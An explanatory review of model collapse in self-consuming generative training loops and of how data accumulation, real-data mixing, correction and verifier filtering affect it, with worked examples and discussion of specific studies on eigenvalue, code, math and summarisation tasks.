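# Human and Automated Verification as a Brake on Self-Consuming Training Loops

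## Self-consuming training and how it degrades models

Generative models, which produce text, code or images, learn from very large collections of examples. Until a few years ago, people made nearly all of these examples, but models now produce a growing share. Training data that a model produced is called synthetic data, and real data includes text that people wrote, photographs they took and measurements of the world.

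Some synthetic data gets into training sets by accident. Developers gather text by crawling the web, where language models now write a substantial and growing share of the text, according to *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026). Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, also found pictures from several earlier image generators in LAION-5B, the open dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Developers also add synthetic data on purpose, because it costs little, it can stand in for private records in fields such as medicine, and real data are running short.

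*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) describes the self-consuming training loop as an algorithm: train a model on real data, sample from it, build a new dataset from the samples (alone or together with older data), train the next model on that dataset, and repeat. Model collapse is a loss of accuracy or variety over the generations of such a loop, though researchers define it in several narrower ways.

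### A worked case

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is a very simple generative model with only two parameters, a mean and a variance. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and we fit a new one to n samples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted mean is the average of the samples, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from that mean. That is smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average, with an expected value of σ²(1 − 1/n).

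Now throw the samples away, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again. The same factor applies in every round, so that after k rounds

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 100, the factor is 0.99, so on average about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. The median run keeps only about 13%, because the random errors multiply from round to round and a few runs whose variance happens to drift upward raise the average.

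The standard correction for the bias, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance constant but does not prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that, even with this correction, the variance goes to zero in every run after a number of rounds roughly proportional to n.

The mean also drifts, because each fitted mean differs from the previous one by a random amount and there are no real samples left to correct the error. In the maximum-likelihood version, the expected squared distance between the current mean and the true one is σ² × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^k], which equals the variance the curve has lost on average. After 100 rounds with n = 100, the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true mean. If the loop runs for long enough, the curve narrows to a spike about as far from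 the true mean as a single random draw from the real data would be.

Self-consuming training tends to remove rare cases first. If a bell curve keeps its mean but shrinks to 37% of its original variance, values within one original standard deviation of the centre rise from 68% of the output to about 90%, while values more than two standard deviations out fall from about one in 22 to one in 1,000. The loss is more abrupt for words. A word that makes up less than one part in M of a language will on average appear less than once in M sampled words, and a model that learns only word frequencies cannot produce a word missing from its training data, so no later generation recovers it. Suresh and colleagues give a lower bound of 1 − exp(−λ/k) on the probability that a word occurring λ times in the original data survives k rounds. For ten rounds, the bound is above 99.99% for a word that occurred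 100 times, but only about 10% for a word that occurred once.

Suresh and colleagues find these rates somewhat reassuring, since real training sets are enormous and a large n makes collapse slow. But this depends on near-ideal fitting, and finite samples are the only source of error in the bell-curve example. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) lists two more errors that affect neural networks, even with a dataset of unlimited size: the network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may skew the result.

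### The first demonstrations

In a study circulated in 2023 and published in *Nature* in July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model continue each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the next 64, trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on those continuations, and repeated this over several generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The measured damage was milder than this example suggests. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. When the researchers put a random 10% of the original data back in at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

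Alemohammad and colleagues did the same with image generators, training each generation from scratch. The first generation's synthetic faces had faint cross-hatching, which grew more visible with every round. The researchers also tested a sampling setting, common in image generators, that favours typical, good-looking outputs over unusual ones. With it on, image quality held up, but variety fell faster than without it.

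Briesch and colleagues found the same split between correctness and variety in text. They trained a small language model on 10,000 logical expressions that all evaluate to True, so that a computer could check every output. In the loop that used only synthetic data, the share of correct expressions dropped by about 20% at first, then climbed until the whole sample was correct by the sixth generation. Variety fell throughout, and by generation 39 the model had collapsed to a single point, though it would still have scored perfectly on a test of correctness alone.

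Whether the models in these experiments collapsed depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. Some are about error on real data, and count any increase, only a catastrophic increase, or only an increase without limit as collapse. Others are about changes in what the model has learned, such as shrinking variance, lost rare cases, blurred categories or invented content. Under another definition, collapse means that extra data no longer improve the model at the usual rate.

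Whether a model counts as collapsed can depend on the definition used. One of Alemohammad and colleagues' curves shows the error of a face generator doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. They counted this as collapse, because the error had risen, but another team concluded from the same curve that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data, yet some of their own results fit neither description. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the field still has no general definition of collapse.

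### Two remedies that need no verifier

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) disagreed about the curve in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objecting to how the early experiments handled old data. In the bell-curve example, each generation's samples replace the previous ones. Developers seldom work this way. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore compared replacement with accumulation, in which each new model trains on the real data plus everything earlier models have produced.

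"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares two ways of training successive generations of models: replacing the training data with the previous model's output (replacement), or adding that output to the existing data (accumulation). In language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, the error rose from generation to generation in every configuration with replacement. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell, although those models also trained for more steps, which may account for some of the fall. The error of a generator of molecular structures also held steady with accumulation. In an image model trained on faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulation, and later generations stopped drawing glasses and accessories.

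A proof for linear regression shows why accumulation works. Each generation adds random error to what the next one learns. If new data replace the old, each generation contributes the same amount of error, and the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the contribution of generation i shrinks like 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many generations there are. If ever larger amounts of purely synthetic data replace the old data, contributions shrink like 1/i, and the total still grows without limit, but slowly.

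The other remedy keeps the real data and limits how much synthetic data goes in beside them. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a loop in which each model continues training on all the real data plus λ synthetic samples for every real one. They proved that the loop is stable if

λ × (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

where ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type, and L and α describe how smoothly and how sharply the likelihood peaks around that best model. If the model type can represent the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition is simply fewer than one synthetic sample for every two real ones. An error then shrinks by a factor of λ/(1 − λ) per round: with one synthetic sample for every four real ones, a third of the error is left after each round. That proof assumes unlimited samples.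 With finite samples the model stays within a neighbourhood of the best one, and the condition is sufficient, so a loop that violates it may still be stable. One of their image generators in fact stayed stable on small pictures with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, while another, trained on faces, needed λ below a half.

Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, and that a loop needs enough fresh real data in every generation. Bertrand and colleagues dispute this. They probably disagree partly because one team trained every generation from scratch and the other continued from the previous model. In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived bounds for simplified image generators that are compatible with both conclusions. The error stays under control if the datasets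 or the share of real data are large enough, but without any real data, the sample size must grow with the fourth power of the number of generations to control it.

*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with the stability results, because a model's error can stay bounded indefinitely without falling.

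Neither accumulating nor mixing data adds knowledge. A model's parameters come from its real training data, and a synthetic sample comes from those parameters and a random number generator, so the sample cannot contain more information about the world than the real data did. Synthetic data may still help a model that has made poor use of its real data. Fu and colleagues found that when the amount of real data stays fixed, adding synthetic data makes results worse at first, then better again past a threshold. But if the original dataset left out a fact or got it wrong, neither method can fix that. Fixing it requires outside information, either from fresh real data or from a person or system that can tell good samples from bad ones.

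### Synthetic data in current training

Developers were already checking their synthetic data when the *Nature* paper appeared. Transformer's 2024 article *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* described how Meta used synthetic examples in Llama 3.1 for data that people rarely write down or that is expensive to collect, such as multilingual examples and records of a model using web search. Companies ran automatic tests on synthetic mathematics and code, or had people filter the data, before training on it. According to Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, practitioners still rarely use synthetic data raw. They screen it with grammar checkers, other language models acting as judges, image classifiers or human annotators. Some researchers now train without human data. *It's All Training* (2026) presents what its subtitle calls a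 fully synthetic recipe for language models.

It is hard to tell from outside whether collapse has already affected released models. *Dream machine* (2026), a first-person essay and so a weak source, calls the published evidence mixed and adds that most companies have not disclosed how much synthetic content they filter out. Without that information, a new model that shows no degradation could mean either that synthetic data do little harm or that the filters work.

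Direct tests of this degradation are small. Myakala and Namburi (2026), in *SynthSentry*, built a score for detecting synthetic text in a training corpus and found that further training on such text did not reduce a model's accuracy. However, their synthetic text was only one generation deep, so the test has little bearing on what happens after ten. Schaeffer and colleagues weighed the literature by how closely each experiment resembles the way large laboratories train, and judge that developers can readily avoid the most dramatic scenarios. They take one danger seriously, the disappearance of rare data, which is also the damage an average score is least likely to reveal.

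*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* points out that the formal analyses follow a single chain in which each model learns from the one before. In practice, thousands of models draw on the same web, and one company's model can learn from another's output without anyone intending it.

Yi and colleagues call the common practice "generate-verify-retrain". A model generates a batch of samples, and a person, a program or another model verifies each one. The next model trains on the approved samples, sometimes with real data mixed in, and then generates the next batch. Because the verifier's judgements come from outside the model, they can add information that accumulating and mixing data cannot. Under some conditions, they pull every generation toward one fixed point, which depends on what the verifier treats as correct.

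## What it means to filter or correct synthetic data

Filtering synthetic data keeps the samples that a verifier accepts and drops the rest. Correction repairs the faulty samples and keeps them in the training data. Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 arithmetic problems. After perfect filtering, the next model trains on 700 correct solutions and none for the other 300 problems. After perfect correction, it trains on 1,000 correct solutions, including 300 that the first model did not find.

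Correcting synthetic data demands more of the verifier than filtering it. Filtering only requires a verdict, but correcting requires finding the error and writing something better. The same distinction appears in *Scaffold Write Debug* (2026), a paper on teaching students to write proofs, where a student who calls a proof incorrect must also locate the error, explain it and rewrite the proof.

Detecting machine-written text is different from verifying it, because a detector classifies text by origin, not by correctness. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector and used it to give likely human text more weight in training. This prevented collapse in two language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved them when the data contained enough human text. But this method would give less weight to a correct model-written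 proof and more to a false human-written claim. It also has no human text to favour in a fully synthetic batch.

A filter accepts or rejects each sample, and the next model learns to imitate the accepted ones. In reinforcement learning with graded rewards, the verifier instead scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Where no exact check exists, the score is an approximate judgement of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that choosing outputs by such a score raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

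Checking synthetic data can add information from outside the model that produced it. For example, a model might answer a question correctly one time in five. If the next model trains on all of the answers, it will also be right about one time in five, and generating a million more answers would only make the estimate of that share more precise. If someone marks the answers and drops the wrong ones, a model that fits the rest well will nearly always answer that question correctly. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) argue that curation has to bring in an outside signal to prevent collapse, and they count human rewrites of poor answers and ratings from a separate model as examples.

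### Correction with an ideal corrector

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, extended the stability proof of Bertrand and colleagues to loops with correction. The λ synthetic samples for every real one now pass through a corrector of strength γ before the model trains on them. In the theory, the corrector replaces the model's distribution with a blend:

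corrected distribution = (current model + γ × best model) / (1 + γ)

The best model is the model of the chosen type that comes closest to the real data. There is no correction when γ = 0. When γ = 1, half of the corrected samples come from the best model, and this share approaches 100% as γ grows.

Their Theorem 4.3 covers a loop that starts close enough to the best model and satisfies

λ × (1 + Lε/α) < (1 + γ)/(2 + γ)

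where ε, L and α mean what they did in Bertrand and colleagues' condition. In such a loop, correction divides the guaranteed shrinkage factor by 1 + γ in every round. In the earlier case of one synthetic sample for every four real ones, correction with γ = 1 lowers the bound on the error left after each round from a third to a sixth. After three rounds, the bound is less than half a percent of the original error, against about 4% without correction.

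Only the part of the blend that comes from the current model carries that model's errors forward, and this part is 1/(1 + γ) of the whole. The rest is the same in every round, regardless of the current model's errors. But even a very strong corrector does not bring the error to zero, because each round still trains on a limited number of samples with an imperfect procedure.

Theorem 4.3 assumes an ideal corrector that draws samples from the best model, which is what the training is trying to find. Anyone who already had such a corrector would not need the training loop. The theorem therefore describes correction that is always in the right direction, and γ measures only its strength. Gillman and colleagues had to test by experiment whether a cruder corrector would work.

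They first tested correction on handwritten digits. They replaced each generated image with the nearest of 16 average images of the same digit, computed from the 12,000 real training images. After 50 generations with three synthetic images for every two real ones, the uncorrected loop produced many illegible digits, but the corrected loop did not. The corrector used only the original real data. It kept the synthetic part of the training set near that data but reduced it to at most 160 different images.

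The main experiment was on human movement. The Human Motion Diffusion Model turns a written description, such as a person crawling across the floor, into a sequence of skeleton poses. Some of its motions are physically impossible, with feet that slide, float or sink through the floor. Gillman and colleagues passed each synthetic motion to Universal Humanoid Control, a program that makes a body in a physics simulator imitate the motion as closely as the laws of physics allow. The next generation of the model trained on these imitations. For comparison, they ran one loop on uncorrected synthetic motions and trained another model on real motions alone. All three ran for 50 generations.

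The experiments with 2,794 real motions added between 5% and 25% as many synthetic ones. Those with 64, 128 or 256 real motions added between 25% and 100%, or up to one synthetic motion for every real one, so the real data always stayed in the loop. With 64 real motions and a ratio of 100%, the loop without correction collapsed. Its output drifted away from the real motions, and its match to the written descriptions stopped improving. The corrected loop improved more steadily and ended close to the model trained on real motions alone. Three more runs with different random seeds gave the same pattern, although the loop was less stable at 100% than at lower ratios, and correction helped less as the real dataset grew.

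The theorem does not cover the 100% result. However strong the correction, the right-hand side of the condition stays below one, so the theorem always requires fewer synthetic samples than real ones. Gillman and colleagues offer a conjecture for the cases it leaves out. The corrected loop generally did not beat training on real data alone, so correction seems to have made the synthetic motions harmless but not useful. The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the method works only where a corrector is available. They had to leave out movements that involve chairs, because Universal Humanoid Control does not handle objects by default.

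### How much trusted labelling a loop needs

People cannot correct every sample as a physics simulator can, so Amin and colleagues asked how little outside help is enough. They concluded that almost any amount is enough under some strong assumptions.

In their procedure, the current model writes k answers to every prompt in a fixed set. A quality check, which they assume to be perfect, picks out a correct answer to each prompt if there is one. A labeller, such as a person, answers each remaining prompt once. Only a share b of the labeller's answers has to be correct, and nobody marks which ones. The model's correct answers and all the labeller's answers join the training data, with the labeller's answers given a fixed total weight w. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

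For any tolerated error rate δ, the final model then answers a random prompt correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that b and w are above zero and the number of rounds T satisfies

T ≥ ln(2/δ)/b + 2w/(bδ) + 1

The model must also write at least (2 ln T + ln N)/b answers per prompt, where N is the number of prompts. The guarantee fails with probability at most 1/T. If nine in ten of the labeller's answers are wrong, the tolerated error is 5%, the weight w is 0.05 and there are 1,000 prompts, the loop needs 58 rounds and 151 answers per prompt. Halving b roughly doubles both numbers.

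Bad labels are enough because the check preserves the gain from any that happen to be correct. In every round the labeller gets at least a share b of the unsolved prompts right, so their number falls by at least that share. With b = 0.1, at most about 35% of the prompts remain unsolved after ten rounds. Once a correct answer is in the training data, the next model will probably produce it at least once in its k attempts. That answer passes the check and enters the data again in later rounds until it outweighs the old wrong labels. If b or w is zero and the first model is wrong on every prompt, the loop never contains a correct answer, however many rounds it runs.

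The procedure resembles boosting, a standard machine learning method that builds an accurate classifier out of many weak ones, each slightly better than guessing, by making each new classifier concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Amin and colleagues send the labeller to the hardest prompts for the same reason. However, boosting assumes reliable data and a weak learner, whereas they assume a learner that fits its data perfectly and outside data that are weak.

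The theorem holds for a weight w arbitrarily close to zero, which Amin and colleagues admit follows from assuming a learner that fits even the rarest example. The condition on b looks harder to meet, because the labeller must keep getting the same share of prompts right as the easy ones disappear and only hard ones remain. Amin and colleagues expect a person working unaided to fall short, but say people can improve the model's near misses instead of starting from nothing. That may well keep b from falling, but it makes the labeller less independent of the model.

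They tested the procedure with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and short Python tasks from the MBPP dataset. The table shows the share of test problems that each version solved.

| Training | Mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Five rounds on all of its own answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
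| Five rounds on its correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus weak labels for the problems it failed | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| The same, plus weak labels for random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

Checking made the largest difference in both subjects. Weak labels helped further in mathematics, though some were wrong, but barely changed the Python test scores, perhaps because there were only 374 training problems. Sending labels to the hardest problems gained less than three points in mathematics and nothing in Python. The labeller in these experiments was the original Gemma model, not a person. It had a fixed budget of extra attempts, which the researchers sorted into right and wrong with the same automatic check. The experiments therefore support the theory's account of the loop but do not measure how much human effort the loop would take.

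### Filtering alone

Training only on correct answers is plain filtering. On the Python training problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 22.7% to 62.6% over five rounds, while the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 69%. This suggests that filtering made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but did not enable it to solve new ones. With weak labels, the share solved at least once rose to 84%. In mathematics, filtering did raise the share solved at least once in eight attempts, from 62.6% to 72.8%, though some of that gain may also be greater reliability.

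Both tasks have answers that a computer can check, but summarising scientific articles does not. Adapala (2025) tried filtering on that task in *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* and claims that selection reverses the decline that self-consuming training causes.

In each of five generations, Adapala had the instruction-following version of Google's Gemma 2B write 100 summaries, then trained it further on those that passed a filter. The filter accepted summaries that scored above 0.15 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording appears in the same order in a reference summary. One control group trained on all 100 summaries, and another trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered set. Adapala ran the experiment three times and tested the models on 50 articles not used in training.

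The starting model scored 0.1746. After five generations, the model trained on everything scored 0.1684 and the model with random discarding 0.1672, losses of about 4%, while the filtered model's score was unchanged from the start at 0.1746. Adapala reports a 6.6% improvement for the filtered model, but measures it from 0.1638, that model's score after its first round. On two other automatic measures, the filtered model ended slightly above the starting model. Two people who rated 30 summaries without knowing their source also preferred the filtered model to the unfiltered one, for example by 4.5 to 3.8 out of five on factual accuracy.

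So filtering probably kept the model's scores steady while the controls' scores fell. Even this is uncertain, because Adapala let some summaries below the threshold through to imitate careless reviewing. Adapala calls the probability of this small but sets it at one minus the model's average score. If that average was near 0.17, as it was on the test articles, the filter would have accepted more than 80% of the summaries it should have rejected, and it would be hard to explain why it beat random discarding. Adapala also acknowledges that the study covers only one task and one size of model.

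### Whether checking is easier than producing

Filtering and correction save effort only if judging a sample takes less work than producing a good one. Amin and colleagues consider this true of many applications, and it is clearly true of some tasks. A compiler and a set of tests can check a program in seconds. A Sudoku solution takes a long search to find but is quick to check against the rules. *RLVE* (2025), which describes training tasks with automatic checks, includes an example from calculus. A program generates a function f, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The program then compares the model's answer with f, so it never has to compute an integral.

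In theory, checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. If a question has exactly one correct answer, finding it is harder than checking it, on the widely held but unproven assumption that P ≠ NP. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that checking can be the harder task when many answers are correct. For example, it is easy to produce two graphs with different structures, since any two with different numbers of edges will do, but it can be hard to tell whether two given graphs differ in structure. Checking can also be easy when many answers are correct. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and one division shows whether a number is odd.

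Evidence from difficult mathematics tentatively supports the same conclusion. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to open-ended problems, with human experts as the standard. Every model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A verifier that accepted every step would match the model's own success rate, so a higher score means only that the model correctly rejected more steps than it wrongly rejected, and it could still have missed most errors.

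Formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, seem to offer the strongest check. But according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), translating an ordinary proof into formal language often takes more effort than writing it did, and the formal statement may not express what its author meant. The paper also casts doubt on whether AI-written formal proofs help, because people cannot inspect the long ones. This goes too far, since a proof checker does not depend on anyone reading the proof. People still have to read the statement being proved, because the checker will not detect a mistake in it.

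The same difficulty comes up wherever someone has to write the standard before it can be applied. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), research that finds checking easier than producing nearly always compares solving a problem with judging a solution against an existing standard. Writing the standard is itself a form of production, and the tests that language models write for code are often too weak to be reliable checks.

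*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check tests an answer without redoing the work. If an AI system claims that multiplying the vector (1, −1) by a certain matrix stretches it to three times its length, a student can do the multiplication, see that the vector comes out unchanged, and reject the claim, even without knowing how to find eigenvectors. An unbounded check, such as deciding whether a mathematical model fits a situation or whether a step in a proof is valid or only plausible, takes roughly as much skill as doing the work, and Osano thinks it often takes more.

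Osano gives the example of a fishery. In a common model, a fish stock grows at rate r towards a maximum size K, and the largest catch it can sustain is rK/4 a year. With r = 0.4 and K = 10,000 tonnes, that is 1,000 tonnes, and the calculation is correct. But if the lake can hold only 9,000 tonnes, the largest sustainable catch is 900, and taking 1,000 every year wipes out the stock. Substituting numbers back into the equations will not reveal the error, which is in the choice of assumptions and in giving a single figure without a margin. Osano offers worked examples but no new data, though the studies of how people read proofs give the argument some support.

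Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight undergraduates to judge four student-written arguments for the theorem that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The undergraduates tended to look at surface features and had very limited ability to tell whether an argument proved the theorem. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians do the same kind of task and found that they checked some steps by constructing rigorous proofs of their own. Both samples are tiny, and both studies concern people reading proofs written by people.

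*Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes a later study, by Inglis and Alcock, that compared mathematicians with undergraduates. The mathematicians all recognised the arguments with clear mistakes as invalid, while the undergraduates did so about half the time, no better than chance. On arguments whose validity was debatable, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. A training loop that relies on human verdicts therefore gets a much better filter for clear mistakes from experts than from novices. It is less clear that experts would improve the filter on debatable arguments, where even the correct verdict is in dispute.

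## How accurate a filter must be

A verifier can reject correct samples and accept wrong ones, and the harm from these mistakes depends on how often the model is wrong. The generator error rate, p, is the share of the model's raw outputs that are wrong. The true acceptance rate, φ, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct sample, and the false acceptance rate, ψ, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The difference φ − ψ is the verifier's discrimination, J. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts samples at random or accepts everything has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong sample than a correct one.

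Suppose a model produces N samples. The verifier accepts (1 − p)φN correct samples and pψN wrong ones, so most of the accepted data are correct when

(1 − p)φ > pψ

Rearranging gives φ > p(φ + ψ), or

p < φ/(φ + ψ) = p*

The breakdown point, p*, is the generator error rate above which most of the data that pass the filter are wrong.

If a model is wrong 30% of the time, 1,000 samples will contain about 700 correct ones and 300 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct samples and 20% of wrong ones will accept 630 of the correct samples and 60 of the wrong ones, so 8.7% of the accepted data will be wrong. The breakdown point, where half of the accepted data are wrong, is a model error rate of 0.90/1.10, or about 82%.

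The odds of a correct sample (correct samples divided by wrong ones) were 700 to 300 before filtering and 630 to 60 after it, so filtering multiplied them by φ/ψ = 4.5. If each new model makes mistakes exactly as often as its training data does, and the verifier stays the same, the odds grow 4.5-fold every round. The error rate then falls from 30% to 8.7% after one round, to about 2% after two and to 0.5% after three.

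The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of φ to ψ, so a very strict verifier can have a higher p* than one with better discrimination. A verifier that accepts 30% of correct samples and 2% of wrong ones has a J of 0.28, against 0.70 in the example above. But its ratio is 15, its breakdown point is 0.94, and only 2.8% of the data it accepts from the same model are wrong. It also accepts fewer samples, 216 out of 1,000 instead of 690. That is a good tradeoff if more samples are easy to generate and the rejected correct samples are not all of one type. If a reviewer starts to accept samples without judging them, φ and ψ both rise towards 1, which moves J towards zero and p* towards one half.

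### A sudden switch in theory

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved that p* can separate complete success from complete failure. In their simplest setting, each data point is a list of numbers belonging to one of two classes, and each class clusters around its own centre. A model labels the points and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier then keeps each labelled point with probability φ or ψ, independently of the others. A linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, trains on the remaining points.

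Their Theorem 4.2 says that, as the amount of data grows without limit, the new classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on 100% of new points if p is below p*. If p is above p*, it agrees on 0%, because it has learned the opposite of the true labels. With the verifier from the example above, the successor would match the best possible classifier on every new point if the original model were wrong 81% of the time, but on none if it were wrong 83% of the time.

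The switch is so abrupt because there are only two classes, so a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one. Each accepted point therefore supports either the right boundary or its exact reverse. A penalty on large weights stops the classifier from fitting individual points, so it has to choose one boundary for all of them. The proof rests on showing that the classifier is right if correct points outnumber wrong ones after filtering. With unlimited data, even a tiny majority of correct points is enough.

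Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 1/2. With a perfect verifier, ψ is 0 and the breakdown point is 1, so any model that is sometimes right is good enough.

Feng and colleagues also simulated the same task with limited data, using linear classifiers as verifiers. When the verifier was perfect, the filtered synthetic data were as good as real data. When its boundary was tilted 15 degrees from the true one, training on about 10,000 accepted examples gave better results than training on more, probably because the tilt biases the verifier in one direction and the new classifier learns that bias more precisely from a larger dataset.

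### Eigenvalues

Feng and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of symmetric 5 × 5 matrices. Each matrix has five eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain directions. The task is a convenient test because a computer can generate any number of matrices and check every answer exactly. The transformer, which served as the generator, learned from 200,000 solved examples. An answer counted as correct if its total error was within a set tolerance, usually 1% of the combined size of the five eigenvalues.

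They first checked whether the generator could produce good answers that it failed to choose. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers as the model writes. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

| Tolerance | Model's single answer | Model's choice among 50 | Closest of the 50 to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 90.4% |
| 1% | 20.2% | 19.2% | 60.4% |
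| 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 22.9% |

At the 1% tolerance, the model's 50 candidates included a correct answer for 60.4% of the problems, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%. More searching did not help without an outside verifier. The last column is an upper limit on what selection could achieve, since picking the closest answer requires knowing the true one.

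For the main experiment, they had the generator answer millions of new problems, filtered the answers, and trained a new transformer from scratch on 1 million to 10 million of them. Every verifier accepted all answers within the 1% tolerance, so φ was always 1. The verifiers differed only in ψ, the share of wrong answers they let through, which ranged from 0 to 1. So p* was 1/(1 + ψ) and ranged from 1 down to 0.5.

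Without a filter, even 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times the generator's own training set, produced a model worse than the generator. Feng and colleagues use "model collapse" for any case where a model trained on synthetic data performs worse than the model that generated the data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Accuracy rose as the verifier improved, and with 10 million examples the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65. At that point ψ, the share of wrong answers the verifier keeps, is about 0.54, so the verifier only had to reject a little under half of the wrong answers.

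In Feng and colleagues' table, the generator solved 20.2% of problems at the 1% tolerance, so its error rate was 79.8%. They write that the error rate is close to 0.65, and therefore that the result reflects the sudden switch in the theorem, but 0.65 is closer to the generator's accuracy at the 2% tolerance. If the theorem applied, gains would begin only when p* passed 0.80, which means rejecting about three quarters of the wrong answers.

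The new model therefore overtook the generator while most of its training data were still wrong. With φ = 1 and ψ = 0.54, only about 32% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 20.2% among the unfiltered answers, but a model that learns from all its examples can benefit from the difference. The wrong answers also varied, because there are countless ways to get five eigenvalues slightly wrong, whereas in the theorem all the errors support one opposite answer.

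The same experiment shows that the 4.5-fold improvement in the worked example is a best case. With a perfect verifier, every training answer was within tolerance, but the new model was right less than half the time on new matrices. The new model matched the generator when about 32% of its training answers were correct, and it then solved only about 20% of test problems. Training loses accuracy, and the filter has to make up for that loss before the new model can improve on the generator.

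The model's starting point also matters. In another comparison at the 2% tolerance, a new transformer trained on a million answers from 50-candidate searches reached 84.0%, while the generator reached only 74.1% when it continued training on the same answers.

### News summaries and the wrong kind of expert

Summaries can't be checked exactly, so Feng and colleagues had to adapt the definitions of p, φ and ψ. They scored each summary from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a human-written one, a measure called ROUGE-1. A summary that scored 0.3 counted as 30% correct and 70% wrong, and they calculated the three quantities from these fractions.

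They trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, and had it summarise all of the articles. They then selected between an eighth and a half of these summaries in one of four ways and trained Llama-2 on the result:

- A perfect selector kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones.
- Llama-3, a newer model trained on the whole collection, kept the summaries it found most predictable.
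- The Llama-2 generator kept the summaries it found most predictable itself.
- A control kept summaries at random.

Random selection produced a worse model than the generator when both were trained on the same amount of data, but with more data the model nearly matched the generator. Models trained on the perfect selector's choices beat the generator every time, and with the strictest selection, the model even beat one trained on all the human summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but as a selector it did about as badly as random selection, while selection by Llama-2 itself produced a model that beat the generator.

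The measured p* of each selector matched this ranking. Feng and colleagues explain that p* depends on how the verifier's judgements relate to the generator's mistakes, as well as on the verifier's skill at the task. Llama-3 wrote well, but how predictable it found Llama-2's summaries was a poor guide to their quality. They think Llama-2's own selection worked because it favoured easy examples and because the full collection contained articles the generator had not trained on, which added new information.

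This result is weaker than the one for eigenvalues. Word overlap with a reference summary is a poor measure of accuracy, and measuring how predictable a text is does not check whether it is accurate. Llama-3 might have been a much better verifier if prompted to compare each summary with its article. But the experiment shows that a stronger model is not automatically a better filter, and that φ and ψ are worth measuring on the outputs that need filtering before training on them.

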